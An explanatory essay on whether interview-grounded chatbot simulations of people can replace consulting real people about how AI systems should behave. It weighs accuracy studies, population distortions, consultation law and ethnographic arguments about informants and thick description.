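# Whether chatbots built from interviews can replace consulting people about AI values

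## Interview-grounded chatbots, informants and consultation

An interview-grounded chatbot is a language model that uses transcripts of interviews with real people to answer questions in the first person, roughly as an interviewee might have. Anthropologists have built such chatbots to revisit their fieldwork, and social scientists have built them to predict survey answers. Companies sell related products to marketing departments. Dina (2026), in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*, reported a $2 billion valuation for a start-up whose clients survey simulated customers instead of running market research. AI companies could clearly use the technique when deciding how their systems should behave. People disagree about whether it can replace consultation, partly because some doubt its accuracy and partly because they have different views of what consultation is for.

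Suppose an AI company has interviewed 200 people about its assistant, including teachers, nurses and parents. Months later, its staff have to decide whether the assistant should urge a teenager who confides a serious worry to tell a parent, a question no interviewer raised. They can load the transcripts into a chatbot and ask it that afternoon, or they can write to the 200 people, explain what they are considering, and wait for replies.

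The case is invented, but AI companies do hold material of this kind. Anthropic (2025) had a version of its model Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each, and published the transcripts with their consent. The company said it ran the interviews because usage records could not show how people felt about Claude or what they did with its output afterwards. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, the same tool interviewed 80,508 users in one week.

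*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that explore replacing human participants with language models. Fourteen cited speed and scale as reasons to do so, eight cited cost, eight the chance to add demographic diversity, and six the protection of participants from harm. The advantages in speed and cost are smaller now that AI interviewers make it cheaper to go back to people, though people still take longer to reply than a chatbot does.

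### Informants, stakeholders and consultation

An informant is a person who tells a researcher about their own life or community. The word was once a neutral label in ethnography, the study of a community by spending long periods among its members. Leve (2022), in *Interlocutors*, describes how ethnographers have looked for alternatives since the 1980s because they think "informant" reduces people to a source of data and reserves insight for the scholar. Many now say "interlocutor", a partner in conversation. Leve has reservations about that word too, because it puts speech ahead of what a fieldworker learns by being present.

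AnthroBase, an online dictionary of anthropology, connects the older term "informant" with a time when the people anthropologists studied were no longer heard from after fieldwork ended and could seldom respond to what was written about them. Today they often can respond. A chatbot built from old transcripts partly brings back the earlier situation, because the interviewee doesn't see the new questions or the answers given in her name.

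The anthropologists Robert Levy and Douglas Hollan distinguished two roles a person can have in an interview. In their example, a Tahitian man is an informant when he describes how his people carry out a rite of passage, and a respondent when he talks about whether the rite changed his own life. The broader sense of "informant" covers both roles, but the difference matters to anyone reading the company's transcripts. A nurse might describe both how her colleagues use the assistant, which is evidence about nurses, and her own unease about it, which is evidence about her.

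Stakeholder elicitation means using surveys, interviews or discussions to ask the people affected by a decision what they want and why. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) traces the term "stakeholder" to the organisational sciences and "participant" to design. It finds that research on participation in AI focuses more on how people take part than on who they are.

Consultation is narrower, in that a body about to make a decision asks for views and owes those who respond some account of what it did with their answers. English courts have made this a test, which Care England's *Moseley v Haringey LB* (2022) summarises. The body must consult while its proposal is still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to consider it intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the responses into account. The case arose from a London council's changes to council tax support.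 According to the UK Supreme Court, the resident who brought the appeal had received full benefit until April 2013 and then had to pay 19.8% of the tax. The central issue was whether the council had given residents enough reasons for its proposal.

That duty falls on public authorities and does not ordinarily apply to a private company choosing how its assistant behaves. The test still shows that the 200 transcripts lack any response to the reasons for the company's proposal, because the interviews took place last spring, before the company had made it.

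A persona is a description of a real or invented person whom a user tells a language model to speak as. It may be a single line giving age, race and party, or a full life story. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) explain that researchers put a pollster's questions to many personas and combine the answers into a simulated public, which they use to pre-test questionnaires or anticipate reactions to messages.

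Chatbot personas can also be built without interviews. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write backstories for invented Americans while developing a system for group discussion. They did not intend the results as accurate forecasts of human behaviour. Unlike an invented persona, one based on an interview can be contradicted by the real person it represents.

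### Three ways of grounding a model in interviews

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the builder cuts the transcripts into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The program converts each question in the same way, finds the passages closest to it, and gives them to the model to answer from. Søltoft, Kocksch and Munk (2024) used this method to ground the ethnographic chatbots in *Synthetic Interlocutors*. The model works only from the passages the search returns, so it may miss a remark made twenty minutes later in the interview that qualifies one of them. It can also combine passages from several people into an answer that reads as one person speaking.

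A builder can instead put one person's whole transcript in the prompt and tell the model to imitate that person. The model can then use everything the person told the interviewer in every answer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this for 1,052 American adults, whose transcripts averaged 6,491 words. The company's 200 interviews would become 200 separate simulations, and somebody would have to decide how to combine their answers.

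In training, the builder adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit a set of examples more closely. The examples may be one person's own words, or many people's interviews paired with their survey answers. With the paired examples, the model learns which opinions tend to go with which life stories, as in the trained version that Park and colleagues compared with their prompted one. After training, no one can point to the passage an answer came from, and a company cannot easily remove the contribution of a person who withdraws consent.

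Consent is a problem for the other methods too. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief on an earlier version of the 1,052-person study, calls for monitoring and consent mechanisms because such simulations hold sensitive data and can mimic individuals. The professionals Anthropic interviewed agreed to research on their transcripts and to publication, but this does not clearly cover a program that speaks as them.

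However a builder grounds the model, the transcripts will leave some questions open, and the chatbot will usually answer those too unless it is instructed to decline. Those answers come from the model's prior, meaning what it tends to say when the supplied material doesn't settle the question. If none of the 200 interviewees talked about teenagers and their parents, the prior may supply most of the answer to a question about them, but the answer will still be in the voice of a nurse.

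### An archive, a person or a population

Staff may use the chatbot for different purposes. They may treat it as an archive, for example to find out which interviewees mentioned children and in what words. A good answer then matches the transcripts, and anyone who has them can check it.

Those running a consultation may want to know how one particular nurse would answer a question she has never heard. They can settle this by asking her, but not from the record of her interview. The usual measure of a simulation is individual accuracy, or how often it gives the same answer as the person it simulates. People do not always repeat their answers when asked again later, so researchers use test-retest agreement, the rate at which they do, as a practical ceiling on accuracy.

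The staff may instead want the opinion of their users in general, or of the public. The measure is then population fidelity, which is how closely a set of simulations matches the averages, spread and group differences of a real population. Bang and colleagues say a useful simulated public should also capture which opinions go together in the same person, and how stable those opinions are over time.

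Success at one of these tasks does not show success at another. Suppose that 120 of the 200 interviewees would want the assistant to urge the teenager to tell a parent, and 80 would not. A simulation that answers "yes" for everybody is right about 120 people, or 60%, but wrongly reports that everyone agrees. A simulation that assigns 120 "yes" and 80 "no" answers at random gets the total exactly right, but on average it is right about only 72 of the supporters and 32 of the opponents, or 52% of the interviewees. Because a simulation can get the total right and still be less accurate about individuals, Park and colleagues measure accuracy for individuals separately from distortion of the sample.

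Sampling is a further problem. Even 200 flawless simulations would reproduce only the 200 people interviewed, so if the company had recruited them from among its keenest customers, the simulations would represent only that group. A chatbot can also quote every interview correctly and still guess badly about anything the interviewers left out. Or it may predict a woman's answer correctly but invent her reason for it, which does little harm in a forecast but considerable harm if somebody then quotes the reason as her testimony.

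### Two purposes of asking

People who ask others for their views may want to learn what they think or to give them a part in the decision, and often want both. The 2014 judgment in the council tax case, reproduced in Legal Action Group's *R (Moseley) v Haringey LBC*, distinguishes these purposes. Fair consultation tends to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives the relevant information and tests it properly. It also avoids the sense of injustice that people would otherwise feel about a decision made over their heads. The court described a further purpose, underlying both, as "reflective of the democratic principle at the heart of our society". A very good simulation might supply much of the information, but it is harder to see how it could prevent that sense of injustice or serve the democratic purpose.

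Learning what people think is separate from giving them a say. A company can learn a good deal from complaints and usage records without giving anyone a say. A housing co-operative would still have to hold its annual meeting even if its secretary could predict every vote.

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) draw on participatory design literature to distinguish subjects, whose behaviour others observe and model, from participants, whose knowledge and priorities shape the process. They ask for more than consultation on a finished simulation, which they consider participation in form only. They argue that community members should help choose the scenarios, the people whose behaviour the simulation models and the outcomes it measures. Agnew and colleagues emphasise the power people have when they take part in person, because they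 can withhold their data, opt out, express discontent or resist. People lose these options when a surrogate replaces them.

AI companies have a practical reason to care about this second purpose. A company that consults its own simulation of the public is still making decisions by itself, and in research that Anthropic published, only 15% of Americans said they trust AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use.

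### Four positions

One view is that a well-grounded model can replace consultation if it gives the answers people would have given, because the decision-maker then gets the same information sooner and at less cost.

An ethnographer may reply that an informant's voice cannot be separated from the encounter that produced it. Søltoft and colleagues, who built interview-based chatbots themselves, deny that interlocutors are "data sources" whose knowledge a researcher can accurately scrape.

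Defenders of consultation argue that it gives people standing, meaning a recognised place in the decision and a claim to a response. On this view, a simulation that represented everyone's views accurately would still exclude them from the decision.

The remaining position is that AI agents may speak for people who authorise them. Such an agent, called an agent representative, takes part in a decision on behalf of a real person who has briefed it. Defenders of agent representatives hold that people who can inspect and correct their agents are still taking part in the decision.

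Much of the disagreement depends on whether an interview records opinions the person already held or helps to form them. If it records existing opinions, longer interviews and better models should bring a simulation steadily closer to the person. But if the conversation helped to form the opinions, the transcript documents one conversation, and a new question may require another.

Agnew and colleagues distinguish objections to substitution that better models might answer from those that would remain even if accuracy were perfect. Better models might stop inventing facts, keep up with changing attitudes and reflect minority opinion fairly, but Agnew and colleagues think no improvement in the model alone would answer the objections based on representation, inclusion and understanding. This distinction is less sharp than they suggest, because part of what they mean by representation is responsiveness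 to people whose views change, and a simulation that its subjects regularly revised would have some of that. However, that responsiveness would come from bringing people back into the process, which is close to the remedy that Agnew and colleagues propose.

It is also unclear how much it matters whether people have authorised the agents that speak for them. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) object in *Habermolt* that the people behind a simulation cannot see, approve or correct it. They add that simulations cannot show how any specific individual would respond. That claim is too strong for simulations built one-to-one from interviews, which are meant to predict this, but the objection about correction applies fully to them. Anthis and colleagues, who build agent representatives, recommend using them to amplify human input, not to replace it. The 200 people in the company's files gave interviews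 but have not briefed representatives, so the company would have to write to them and ask before turning their transcripts into agents that speak for them.

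## The case that a well-grounded simulation is accurate enough

Defenders of simulation compare it with the consultation a company would really hold. Many people ignore the invitation, and those with free time or strong feelings are more likely to reply, which skews the results. Staff may also have rewritten the proposal by the time they have read the replies. Defenders argue that if the purpose of asking is to learn what people think, the better method is the one that comes closer to their real answers, and researchers can measure which one does. Staff can also try ten drafts of a question on a simulation without tiring respondents.

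Park and colleagues provide some evidence of how hard it is to consult the same people again. Their recruitment firm counted 1,458 people who finished a first round of interviews and surveys. Two weeks later it invited them back for $30, and 1,052 completed the second round. Researchers can query simulations repeatedly without losing participants this way. But adults without a high-school diploma made up only 2.3% of the final sample, against a target of 10.6%, and every later use of the simulations repeats that shortfall.

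The savings are small for a single question. At list prices, an answer cost about 0.3 cents from an interview-based simulation and about 12 cents, before bonuses and recruitment fees, from a returning participant. Even at ten times the participant rate, the company in the earlier example would pay only about $240 to ask all 200 interviewees its question about teenagers. The defenders' case therefore depends more on speed and on being able to ask again than on savings.

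### Fidelity as something to measure

Argyle and colleagues gave this position much of its vocabulary in *Out of One, Many* (2023), which used GPT-3 to imitate respondents to American political surveys. They defined "algorithmic fidelity" as the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in particular groups of people, and proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. They should also be able to infer from an answer the kind of person it describes. Each answer should follow naturally from the description the model received. Together, the answers should show the same relationships between opinions, demographics and behaviour as human data.

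A stereotype could satisfy most of these criteria. If a simulated Republican holds every typical Republican opinion, readers will find the answers plausible and easily guess the party. Comparing the relationships in the simulated data with those in data from real people would reveal the stereotyping. But that comparison does not show whether a simulation matches a specific person. Argyle and colleagues did not need to know this because they were simulating groups.

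Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, set a more demanding standard. They want simulations to produce "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can use as though it came from human subjects. They name five obstacles:

- answers that vary too little
- bias about particular groups
- a tendency to please the user
- humanlike answers that come from processes unlike human ones
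- failure in unfamiliar situations

They consider all five tractable, and recommend giving models richer descriptions of people and training them on social science data. They think simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies.

Their argument is about whether accurate simulations could be developed, and they treat whether anyone should develop them as a separate question. They are also writing about research, where subjects do not usually expect a say in a decision. Anyone who applies the argument to consultation has to add the premise that the only purpose of consultation is to gather information.

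### A thousand Americans and their simulations

The study by Park and colleagues, first released in 2024 and revised in November 2026, is a large test of richer descriptions. An AI interviewed each participant by voice for about two hours, following a script from the American Voices Project, an academic interview study of life in the United States. The script had 99 questions on subjects including childhood, work, health, debt and politics, and the AI added about 82 follow-ups per person.

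Participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To build the simulations, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 material about one person and up to four survey questions at a time. The material was five demographic facts, a paragraph the person had written about themselves, their other survey answers, their whole interview transcript, or the transcript and survey answers together. The model never received the person's answer to the question it was predicting.

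The 2024 version became known for its 85% figure, as in The Decoder's headline *1,000 AI agents can now predict human behavior with 85% accuracy*. This figure is a normalised accuracy, which divides a simulation's accuracy by test-retest agreement, the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again. The simulations therefore matched fewer than 85% of people's answers.

Park and colleagues have since removed 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words, such as one about the person's highest degree, and scored the simulations on the remaining 150. On those questions, interview simulations built with the original model, GPT-4o, had a normalised accuracy of 83%. The researchers later rebuilt every type of simulation with Claude Opus 5.5, and they now report raw accuracy first.

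### What the percentages mean

The table gives the raw results for the 150 questions and two rescaled versions. The first divides each result by the 79.5% test-retest agreement. The second shows how much of the gap between a baseline and test-retest agreement each method closes. The baseline is the score from giving every participant the sample's most common answer.

| Method | Raw accuracy | Divided by test-retest agreement | Share of the distance from most common answer to test-retest agreement |
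|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

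Normalised accuracy makes a weak method look better than it is because it includes answers that can be predicted without knowing anything about the person. Somebody who had never met the participants could score 75% by repeating the majority view. The interview simulations scored 87%, only about half way from that guess to the 100% that would match people's own consistency. Park and colleagues report normalised figures up to a percentage point higher than these ratios, because they divide each person's accuracy by that person's consistency before averaging.

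The demographic simulations were barely more accurate than guessing the majority answer, and those built from people's own short self-descriptions did slightly worse, at 59.7%. Interviews and surveys clearly added knowledge of individuals. A simulation that used both matched the person on 73% of questions and matched a generic simulation, given no information about anyone, on 64%. A simulation that used only demographics matched the person on 61% and the generic simulation on 75%.

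The top result, 75.2%, came from Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. A company facing a new question has no such answers, and collecting them would mean asking many people what they think, which might make the simulation unnecessary.

A defender can fairly point out that people are inconsistent too. If the study's average accuracy held for the company's 200 interviewees, their interview simulations would get about 61 of them wrong on a typical question, while about 41 of the real people would answer differently two weeks later. But people's changes largely cancelled out in the study. Their average answers moved by only 0.03 standard deviations between the two rounds, whereas the interview simulations' averages were off by 0.20. The simulations gave the same answer on 96% of questions when the researchers ran them twice,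 compared with 80% for the same participants, so staff who ask a simulation again will mostly get the same mistakes.

### Interviews did no better than questionnaires

Most of the interview simulations' nine-point lead over demographics came from information about the person that doesn't depend on how they told their story or what they chose to stress. Simulations built from ticked boxes had the same lead. When Park and colleagues replaced each transcript with a bullet-point summary, the simulations kept 91% of the lead. With a random fifth of the transcript, they kept 74%.

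The comparison somewhat favored the questionnaires. For example, when the model predicted somebody's view of sex before marriage, the survey material included that person's view of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. The interview simulations did equally well without such closely related answers, and they scored 0.85 percentage points higher when the researchers compared both with the answers people gave two weeks later. Although these results don't show that the simulations captured a person's voice, they do show that interviews are a good source of information for predicting answers. Interviews may be more useful than questionnaires when nobody knows what the later questions will be.

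The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and judge whether each contained the answers to the survey questions. The transcripts contained explicit answers to about one question in ten, and explicit or implied answers to about four in ten. This combined share was 70% for questions about facts and behaviour, but 24% for social and moral attitudes. For example, someone's account of 17 years on disability benefits makes it easy to infer whether they have a supervisor at work, but gives little indication of their view on the death penalty.

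The simulations were less accurate on social and moral attitudes than on facts and behaviour. Park and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On facts and behaviour, interview simulations scored 0.46, compared with 0.63 for people repeating their own answers. On social and moral attitudes, they scored 0.27, compared with 0.62. Adding survey answers raised the simulations' score on attitudes to 0.40. A view on how an assistant should respond to a troubled teenager is much closer to a moral attitude than to a fact about someone's job, so the overall accuracy figure probably overstates how well interviews alone would predict such views.

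### Eight distortions of the group

Someone who wants to know a population's opinion may care little about errors in simulating individuals if those errors balance out. To test whether they do, Park and colleagues measured eight ways simulations can misrepresent a group, most of them known from earlier studies of demographic prompting. The table compares demographic simulations with those that used both interviews and surveys. The last column shows the share of the gap between demographic simulations and real participants that using interviews and surveys closed.

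| Distortion | What it measures | Demographic simulations | Interview and survey simulations | Real participants | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages | How far average answers are from the real ones, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Compressed variance | Spread of answers relative to participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distorted distributions | How many answer options, on average, answers would have to move to match the real distribution | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
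| Over-correlated answers | Average strength of the correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension | Share of all variation that lies along a single scale | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting | Average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects | Typical size of a simulated effect relative to the real one | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
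| Hyper-rationality | How much further choices lean towards maximum earnings than participants' did | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median reduction in the last column is 53.5%, the figure Park and colleagues report. This is a substantial improvement on demographic prompting, but close to half of a typical distortion remains, and none of the eight disappeared.

The remaining errors make simulated people too similar to one another and their opinions too consistent. For example, a conservative nurse might leave the matter to the teenager, but her simulation may give the view that the model associates with conservatives. The company could then see two distinct camps where many of its users hold a mixture of views, and it might miss a compromise that those users would accept.

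If a public survey already covers a question, it may show the spread of opinion better than a simulation does. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the 2022 GSS, a survey of different people taken two years earlier. On 132 shared questions, about 7% of the GSS answers would have to change to match the participants' distribution, compared with about 11% of the answers from the interview and survey simulations. But a public survey can't predict which person holds which view, and there may be no survey on a question as specific as the company's.

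Defenders expect better models to remove these errors. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Anthis says that another year of work could bring substantial improvements. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5, individual accuracy rose from 65.6% to 69.4% for interview simulations and from 56.2% to 60.4% for demographic ones. But the newer model's interview simulations were less varied, with 84% of the spread found among real people, compared with 93% for GPT-4o. They also exaggerated experimental effects by a factor of 5.2, up from 3.3.

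The evidence that interviews reduce bias between groups is mixed. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park says that interviews include people's idiosyncrasies, so models fall back on generalisations about race less often. In the 2026 results, the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted racial groups was larger for interview simulations (3.6 percentage points) than for demographic ones (1.8). The gap in participants' own consistency was 3.7 points, which may explain part of the difference. By political ideology, the accuracy gap fell from 7.9 points to 5.2 when the model had both interviews and surveys.

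### Choices with money at stake

The richer material did not improve predictions of people's choices in the economic games. In one game, participants decided how much of $5 to give to a stranger. In others, they sent money to a partner who might return some of it, or paid into a shared pot that the researchers doubled and divided equally. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.27 for demographic simulations, 0.28 for interview simulations and 0.29 for those that also used surveys. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21.

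The simulations were less trusting and less generous to the group than real people. Participants sent 68% of their money in the trust game and put 74% into the shared pot, while the simulations with the richest material sent 52% and put in 56%. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Claude Opus 5.5 found a basis in the transcripts for inferring a participant's choice in only 5.5% of cases.

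A defender can say that this failure matters less here than it would for an economist, because consultations collect opinions and do not observe behaviour. That reply is fair if the company only wants to know which rule people would endorse, but less convincing if it wants to know what parents and teenagers would do under that rule. A simulation of their stated values could miss that they would work around a rule they praise.

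### Predicting experiments

The most impressive results for this position come from simulating experiments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to each version of the material, then calculated each effect by comparing the average simulated responses.

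The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. The correlation also stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results. In a second collection, of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

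The predicted effects were systematically too large. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the paper, puts them at around twice the real size. A correlation does not reveal this kind of error, because predictions that exactly doubled every effect would still correlate perfectly with the real results.

Predicting an effect is also different from representing the people in the experiment. An effect is the difference between two averages, so an error that raises both equally cancels out. Suppose 40% of the public would want the assistant to urge the teenager to tell a parent, and a short argument about safety would raise this to 45%. A simulation that shows support rising from 55% to 65% correctly predicts that the argument persuades people, but it wrongly shows majority support both before and after the argument.

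Simulations built from a short self-description were the worst at matching individuals on the GSS, yet in the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the sizes of their experimental effects correlated with the real ones at 0.94. Simulations using full interviews and surveys reached 0.92. Five studies are too few to rank the methods, but they show that simulations can forecast average effects well with little information about the people concerned.

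The forecasts could be valuable to a company choosing between two explanations of a new rule, since it needs to know which will persuade more people. But these correlations do not measure the level of support for the rule, so they cannot show whether people want it. It is also somewhat awkward to replace hearing people's views with a method whose main success is predicting persuasion.

Several of these papers share authors. Robb Willer and Michael Bernstein both worked on the 1,052-person study. Willer also worked on the *Nature* paper, and Bernstein on the 2025 paper by Anthis, Liu and colleagues. Bernstein, Park and Percy Liang cofounded Simile, the start-up valued at $2 billion, and Willer holds equity in it. Park and colleagues disclose these interests and state that their study's design, data collection and initial analyses came before the company. They have also published many results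 unfavourable to simulation, but the case for simulation would be stronger with more tests by people who have no stake in it.

### Harder questions than multiple choice

Critics can object that answers to a fixed-option survey are easier to simulate than a consultation. Somebody else has chosen the topic and written the possible answers, and random guessing is right 35% of the time. People in a consultation can say that the question is badly framed, or propose an option that nobody on the staff had considered. A parent, for example, might reply that the assistant should first ask the teenager whether home is safe. Accuracy on the GSS is very weak evidence of whether a simulation of that parent would raise the point.

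Defenders can reasonably answer that researchers use closed questions because they can score the answers, and that the company will eventually have to turn whatever people tell it into a choice between rules. The simulations also did more than look up answers. Park and colleagues found that interview simulations were still 5 percentage points more accurate than demographic ones on questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied. Defenders could add that the interview itself can be open-ended, so a model can draw on a person's reasons when a new question comes up.

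This answer shows that simulations can go somewhat beyond the material they were built from, but not how far. Park and colleagues report a less encouraging result from Peng and colleagues, who built simulations of people from more than 500 survey answers each and tested them on 19 new studies. These simulations did barely better than ones built from demographics alone. Predicting one GSS answer from an interview about a person's whole life may be much easier than predicting their response to a situation they have never considered.

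The company's transcripts make the task harder still because they cover only its assistant. Park and colleagues warn that detailed interviews are not worthwhile when they cover one subject and the later questions concern another, such as using an interview about fashion to predict views on exercise. A random fifth of each of their transcripts worked well, but the full interviews had covered family, health, religion and politics.

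They also state that their findings "do not establish that simulated observations can, or should, replace human observations". When a use depends on knowing how opinion is spread across a population, they call for checking that the simulations reproduce that spread accurately. To do this for the question about teenagers, the company would need real answers from at least some of the people it hoped to avoid asking.

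## The ethnographic case that an informant's voice cannot be detached from the encounter

Long before language models existed, anthropologists argued about whether being able to reproduce what people say and do amounts to understanding them. Some had a goal much like that of today's simulation builders, and their opponents' objections grew over several decades into a case against separating what people say from the occasion on which they say it.

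### Passing for a member

In 1957 the American anthropologist Ward Goodenough defined a society's culture as "whatever it is one has to know or believe" to behave in ways its members accept. By this definition, a visitor who can order a drink and greet somebody's aunt without causing offence has learned part of the culture. Munk, Olesen and Jacomy recount in *The Thick Machine* (2022) that Goodenough and other "ethnoscientists" tried to write down the rules behind such conduct, and were experimenting with computers by the 1960s.

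A chatbot that nurses took for a colleague would pass much of this test. But the test requires only acceptable behaviour, and a nurse could give several acceptable answers to the company's question about teenagers. The chatbot might give one that sounded right to every nurse who read it but differed from what the nurse it was imitating would say. Goodenough also wanted an account of members' knowledge that other people could learn from. A language model that passes for a nurse doesn't provide one, because nobody can read its weights as a set of rules.

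His approach works best where members agree. In *Models of Culture*, Risjord describes a mid-twentieth-century conception of cultures as uniform across the group. If all the nurses on a ward hand over patients in the same way, one articulate nurse can explain the procedure for all of them. But they probably don't share a view on when to tell a teenager's parents, so one nurse's opinion on that, real or simulated, doesn't represent the others'.

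### Winks and twitches

Geertz (1973) made the best-known objection in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Two boys rapidly close their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. A third boy does the same to make fun of the second. A camera would record the same movement each time. Ryle called a report of the movement alone a "thin description". A "thick description" would explain that one boy was winking and another was mocking him, and which conventions let their friends tell the difference. Geertz thought ethnography consisted of thick description.

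Geertz thought Goodenough had confused culture with the knowledge people need to take part in it. Playing the violin requires certain skills, but having those skills is not the same as playing, just as knowing how to wink is not the same as winking. Geertz also reported a debate over whether the ethnoscientists' rules captured what people really thought or were "merely clever simulations" of it.

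Geertz's own example came from Morocco. In 1968 an informant told him about a Jewish trader named Cohen, whom robbers had attacked in 1912. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to several times the value of his stolen goods, though the French authorities had banned such pacts. With a Berber sheikh's help, he seized the robbers' herds and negotiated a payment of 500 sheep. The French then accused him of spying, jailed him and took the sheep. Geertz stresses that none of this had to happen. Cohen could have dropped his claim, or the robbers' tribe could have fought. Someone who knew all the rules could have listed each party's options without knowing which they would choose.

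A simulation can correctly predict a nurse's "yes" to the company's question without showing why she said it. She might be repeating her hospital's policy, thinking of her own daughter, or giving the answer she expects a company to want. These reasons would support quite different rules, but they all count as the same answer in the accuracy score.

Geertz compared the ethnographer to a doctor, who diagnoses measles but does not usually predict it. He still expected the ideas behind an interpretation to make sense of new events, so later evidence could count against it. But he admitted that interpretive work tends to be hard to assess systematically, and that readers often have to accept or reject it without such an assessment. People who build simulations can fairly say that they at least publish an error rate. Geertz also warned against judging an interpretation by how well it holds together,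 because there is "nothing so coherent as a paranoid's delusion or a swindler's story", and this warning applies to chatbots too.

Clifford Geertz wanted ethnographers to converse with people rather than mimic them. In 1973 he was already unimpressed by claims that computer engineering and other advanced methods would allow anyone "to understand men without knowing them".

### A machine that guesses emojis

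Munk, Olesen and Jacomy built a game to compare the two positions. They assembled 175,000 comments from public Danish Facebook pages, each written by someone who had also reacted to the post with one of five emojis: love, haha, wow, sad or angry. Each emoji had an equal number of comments. They trained a neural network on 80% of the comments, then had it guess the emoji for comments it had not seen. Researchers from their laboratory, all trained ethnographers, played the same game on a home-made arcade machine. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. The network was right 51% of the time, and the ethnographers 52%.

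Neither the network nor the players were very good at guessing how Facebook users had reacted. The network was better at imitating an ethnographer's guesses about those users, and it made some of the same mistakes. Both the network and the players, for example, guessed "angry" for 22% of the "sad" reactions. But the near-tie between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because the players made only 188 guesses and their underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 59%.

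Munk and colleagues then proposed a use for the network that was closer to Geertz's aims. They suggested that it predicted correctly where the meaning was plain, and that an ethnographer could use its errors to find comments with several possible readings. One person wrote fondly about running through a pile of autumn leaves. The network predicted "love", but the person had chosen "haha", perhaps out of embarrassment at a childish pleasure. Another person chose "haha", which may have been a bitter laugh, beside a complaint that teachers could no longer see their own students' tests.

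The idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. Munk and colleagues illustrate it with five correct guesses and five wrong ones, and the right answer was "haha" in all five wrong cases. The network also did not use word order, so some of its errors may be due more to a crude model than to ambiguous comments.

In 2022 they considered it infeasible for a machine to write a thick description. Language models can now write several plausible readings of an ambiguous comment, and would probably score higher at the game. But a higher score would not settle the dispute. The game counts an amused "haha" and a scornful one as the same answer, so a model could predict every "haha" correctly without distinguishing amusement from scorn.

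A company would also have difficulty using errors in this way. Munk and colleagues could find the network's errors because they knew which emoji each person had chosen, but a company asking a new question doesn't yet have people's answers to check against.

### Four ways of claiming authority

An ethnographer returning from the field has to persuade readers to trust their interpretation. *On Ethnographic Authority* (Clifford, 1983) describes four ways of doing so.

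An ethnographer's experiential authority depends on having been there. Bronisław Malinowski's study of the Trobriand Islands included photographs of his tent among the islanders' houses, and readers were meant to trust him partly because he had lived in the village. Clifford notes that when ethnographers spoke of "my people", they in effect meant "my experience".

Ethnographers gain interpretive authority by treating speech and ritual as a text and explaining what it means, as Geertz did with Balinese cockfights. Clifford, following the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, explains that this process removes the individual speaker. A conversation depends on who is talking to whom, and when, but people can read field notes without knowing any of that. The finished book then attributes an explanation that one man gave on one afternoon to a collective author such as "the Balinese."

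An ethnography gains dialogical authority by showing the exchange between ethnographer and informant, including their misunderstandings. Clifford valued such books but observed that a printed dialogue still has one writer. Plato, for example, controls what Socrates and every other speaker says in his dialogues.

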